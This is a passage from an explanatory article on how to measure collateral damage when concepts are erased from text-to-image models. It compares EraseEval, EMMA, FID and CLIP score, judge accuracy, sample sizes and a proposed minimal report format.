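For the other ten methods, M3 was at least 0.96, and M4 was at least 0.94 except for SPM, which scored about 0.8. Fuchi and Takagi conclude that the CLIP score and FID or CMMD do not distinguish the methods well. But M3 and M4 are the only parts of EraseEval that test unrelated prompts. If 1% of the prompts in a batch were for churches and an edit replaced every church, the average CLIP score would fall by 0.0004 under the assumptions used earlier. M3 would be about 0.9987, and EraseEval's total would fall by about 0.03%.

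The results for SDD also suggest that M1 is a poor measure of whether the picture fits the rest of the prompt. SDD lost almost two thirds of its CLIP score on ordinary captions, yet its M1 was the second highest for objects. In the other groups its M1 was about 0.94, and no method scored above 0.98. So descriptions of a broken model's pictures were almost as similar to descriptions of the original model's pictures as a working model's were. For artists' styles, SDD had the highest M2, probably because a broken model seldom draws the removed style and so seldom gets a zero.

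### What a single number hides

EraseEval gives SPM and MACE almost the same total for celebrities, 0.871 and 0.868. SPM does better on M2 (0.749 against 0.589) and MACE does better on M4 (1.000 against 0.808). The total does not show why a developer who cares most about harmless pictures would choose MACE.

Averaging over concepts also hides failures on individual concepts. The published totals match the geometric mean of scores already averaged over concepts. Suppose an edit gets full marks on two concepts, except for an M1 of 0 on one of them. Averaging first gives an M1 of 0.5 and a total of 0.84. Calculating a total for each concept first gives 0 and 1, which average 0.5. The published total falls sharply only when a score is low on average across concepts.

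*EvalGIM* (2024), a software library for testing image generators, offers an alternative called a Pareto front, which keeps every model that no other model beats on all measures. In a comparison of just SPM and MACE, both would stay, and the developer would have to decide which loss matters more. The library can also break results down by group.

### EMMA

*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) reports 13 measures separately. Five concern removal, three concern time and computing resources, two concern retention, two concern bias, and one is FID. The test covers 206 concepts: 79 objects, 50 celebrities, 40 artists' styles, 30 logos and 7 kinds of unsafe content. It uses 30 pictures per prompt from each of five editing methods.

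EMMA measures retention separately for random concepts and for the five concepts most similar to the target, according to ChatGPT. The table shows the results for objects. One method, FMN, is missing because it edits a different version of Stable Diffusion.

| Model | Target absent when named | Random concepts kept | Similar concepts kept | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.7% | 94.4% | 94.5% | 42.85 |
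| CA | 16.5% | 94.4% | 94.2% | 45.04 |
| UCE | 82.6% | 93.4% | 86.0% | 34.64 |
| MACE | 98.6% | 91.6% | 79.4% | 43.90 |
| ESD | 89.7% | 87.8% | 74.6% | 34.81 |

ESD lost the largest number of similar concepts, yet its FID was 8 points better than the original model's. CA kept almost everything, partly because it removed so little, but had the worst FID. Some of the change in FID may be intended, because the batch includes pictures generated from prompts that ask for the removed object.

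FID is even harder to interpret for styles. After ESD removed one artist's style, the classifier recognised similar styles in 20.0% of pictures, down from 68.7%, yet FID improved from 111.10 to 86.44. FID compared the pictures with COCO photographs, so a generator that can no longer imitate paintings may score better.

Some of the retention results are also hard to explain. Accuracy for random other celebrities rose from 78.7% to 89.6% with CA, 86.6% with UCE and 89.9% with MACE, although an edit is unlikely to give a generator new information about what other people look like. CA used more denoising steps than the original model, which could explain its gain but not those of UCE and MACE.

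EMMA's bias measures address prompts that leave a choice open. For gender, the score is

average of (similarity of "person" picture to "man" picture − similarity of "person" picture to "woman" picture)

A developer could use the same formula to check whether pictures for "a place of worship" look more like churches or temples. Wei and colleagues write that ESD consistently increased both gender and ethnic bias. Their main table supports this for gender, but ESD's ethnicity scores there are never higher than the original model's.

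Like GenEval, EMMA would miss the loss of churches, because it takes its objects from COCO's classes.

### Replacing churches with temples on purpose

A developer can test a metric by damaging a batch of pictures by a known amount. Chen's experiments with missing classes did this for FID and similar measures. For the church and the temple, the design could look like this:

1. The original model draws 10,000 benign prompts, including at least 1,000 that ask for a church. It repeats this with several sets of random seeds, and the differences between the batches give each metric's noise floor.
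2. The same model draws the church prompts again with "temple" in place of "church". Using one generator for both keeps the picture quality similar.
3. The developer replaces churches with these temples until they make up a chosen share of the batch, such as 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% or 10%, but keeps the original prompts.
4. The developer repeats each replacement many times and records the smallest share at which each metric moves beyond its noise in 80% of the trials.

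One can estimate some results in advance. In the earlier example, chance typically changed the difference between two average CLIP scores by about 0.0004. To be detected in 80% of trials at the 5% significance level, a change has to be about 2.8 times as large, or 0.0012. Each temple lowers its picture's score by 0.04, so about 3% of the batch would have to change.

The overall TIFA score could be a worse test. With its 4,081 prompts, chance can change the difference by up to about one point, so a fall would have to reach 2.8 points to be detected. If an image of a temple fails two of its six questions, about 8% of the images in the batch would have to change this much to produce that fall.

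The test also needs controls. Replacing church images with other church images from the same model should change a good metric by no more than its noise. Swapping equal numbers of church and temple images between their prompts should change metrics that use the prompts and leave FID unchanged.

A judge that compares pictures in pairs may detect smaller shares. The judge in *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) gets the prompt, a checklist and two pictures, and decides which picture fits the prompt better or declares a tie. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) has its judge compare each pair in both orders, which guards against a preference for whichever picture comes first.

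Suppose a judge compares 10,000 pairs, and the edited model loses 100 of them because it drew temples. If the judge picks a random winner in 1% of the other pairs, the two models' totals of random wins will typically differ by about 10, so the 100 losses are easy to detect. If the judge picks a random winner in 30% of the other pairs, the typical difference grows to about 55, and the same losses are hard to detect. A judge for this task therefore has to declare ties instead of picking winners at random.

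### Does the judge still work on edited models' pictures?

The substitution test uses clean pictures of temples, but an edited model may draw something halfway between a temple and a church. A judge that works well on ordinary pictures may fail on such mixtures.

Wei and colleagues checked three automatic judges against human labels on images from the original model and three edited models, each with four objects removed in turn.

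| Judge | Accuracy on the original model's pictures | Average accuracy on the edited models' pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ML-Decoder | 97.0% | 67.8% |
| CLIP | 96.5% | 50.7% |
| ShareGPT4V | 100.0% | 36.8% |

The judge that made no errors on the original model's pictures was the least accurate on the edited ones. These prompts asked for the removed object, directly or indirectly, so the pictures were probably harder to judge than pictures for benign prompts. But the drop in accuracy is too large to assume that a judge's published accuracy applies to edited models.

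A change in the judge's accuracy can look like damage. Let s be the share of real churches that the judge recognises and f the share of other pictures that it wrongly calls churches. Then

measured share = s × true share + f × (1 − true share)

Suppose both models draw a church 95% of the time and f is 0. If the judge recognises 98% of the original model's churches but only 88% of the edited model's, the measured shares are 93.1% and 83.6%. The apparent loss of 9.5 points comes entirely from the judge.

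To estimate s and f, people can label a sample of pictures from each model without knowing which model made which picture. *Blending Concepts* (2026) checked its judge against five annotators on 200 pictures and against a second judge, and *GenExam* used five experts and 250 pictures. With 200 pictures, a measured accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. A safety study needs a sample of that size from each model, ideally with extra pictures of the concepts that the edit appears to have damaged.

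### How many pictures does one concept need?

Suppose the original model draws a correct church in 95% of pictures, and the developer wants to detect a fall to 85%. The developer accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size if it is real. The number of pictures needed from each model is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ (0.95 − 0.85)² ≈ 137

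or 140 in round figures. The pictures should come from many different church prompts, because 140 seeds for one prompt would test only that prompt. Smaller losses need far more pictures. Detecting a fall from 95% to 92% takes about 1,050 per model.

Testing one concept with 140 pictures takes much less computation than generating 10,000 for general captions, but the developer has to repeat the test for every concept. A hundred concepts need 14,000 pictures per model, still less than half of the 30,000 that some studies generate from COCO. Scoring them would take roughly 23 minutes with VQAScore or two hours with DEPICT, based on the times of about 0.1 and 0.5 seconds per picture that Ramos and colleagues measured on one high-end graphics card. Fuchi and Takagi put the cost of their whole evaluation at about $30.

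If a developer tests a hundred concepts at the 5% level, about five will appear damaged even if the edit harmed none. The developer could require stronger evidence for each concept by dividing the 5% by 100, but this raises the requirement from 140 pictures to about 330. Testing every concept once, then retesting those that appear damaged with fresh pictures, often takes fewer pictures in total. Of five false alarms, only 0.25 on average would appear damaged again.

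### Which concepts to test

A test should use the most pictures for concepts that resemble the target or often appear with it, because previous tests found the greatest damage there. It should also cover less related concepts, because an edit aimed at nudity can affect churches too. A random sample from a large dictionary of concepts shows how widespread the damage might be. If 100 randomly chosen concepts show no loss, up to about 3% of the dictionary could still be damaged, even if the test never misses a loss.

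Developers can also add subjects whose loss would matter to people even if it were rare, such as religious buildings, national dress and medical equipment. Results for these subjects belong in a separate group, because the subjects aren't chosen at random.

Once a list is public, developers can protect exactly the concepts on it, as ReCARE did with "person" and "stars". Testers can guard against this by drawing part of the list only after the edit is finished. In EraseEval, a language model writes the prompts for almost any concept, so a tester can produce new ones each time. If VQAScore is the judge, developers could also adjust an edit until the score looks good, just as *GenAI-Bench* showed they can use it to select better pictures. A second judge that was not used in the tuning would give a fairer result.

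### What FID and the CLIP score are still good for

FID and CLIP score take so little compute that a developer can calculate them after every trial edit, and neither needs a list of concepts. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) compares an existing edit, Diff-QuickFix, with a stronger variant. Both change only the start of the text encoder. On a set of risky prompts, Diff-QuickFix reduced the share of unsafe pictures from 24.81% to 7.09%, and the variant reduced it to 0.75%. But on 1,000 COCO captions, the CLIP score fell from 0.310 to 0.273 with Diff-QuickFix and to 0.187 with the variant. From that score, a developer would know at once that the variant had badly damaged the generator, despite its excellent safety result.

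FID and the CLIP score also let readers compare the results with earlier studies, many of which report little else, as long as the developer includes the original model's scores from the same run.

### A minimal report

A useful report can be short. The table gives an example, with invented numbers, for an edit that removed nudity and replaced nearly all churches with temples.

| Part | What it measures | Original → edited | Typical chance variation in the difference |
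|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scores | FID, 10,000 captions | 14.20 → 14.25 | 0.10 |
| Standard scores | CLIP score, 10,000 captions | 31.31 → 31.27 | 0.04 |
| Structured test | All questions | 76.3% → 76.0% | 0.6 points |
| Structured test | Questions about churches | 94% → 9% | 5 points |
| Retention by concept | Churches, 140 pictures | 95% → 9% | 3 points |
| Retention by concept | Hospitals, 140 pictures | 96% → 94% | 3 points |
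| Paired comparison | Churches, excess over a harmless fine-tune | 0.24 | 0.014 |
| Paired comparison | Kitchens, excess over a harmless fine-tune | 0.02 | 0.014 |

The last column is essential, and the developer can lower its values by generating several pictures per prompt. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimates that with one picture per prompt, the score on its test varied by about 1.3 points for one generator and 2.4 for another. Averaging over four pictures per prompt, each from a different seed, cut the variation to 0.6 and 1.2.

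The report should also state how often the removed concept still appears, which concepts the developer protected during the edit, which version of the judge produced the scores, and how often that judge was wrong on each model's pictures.
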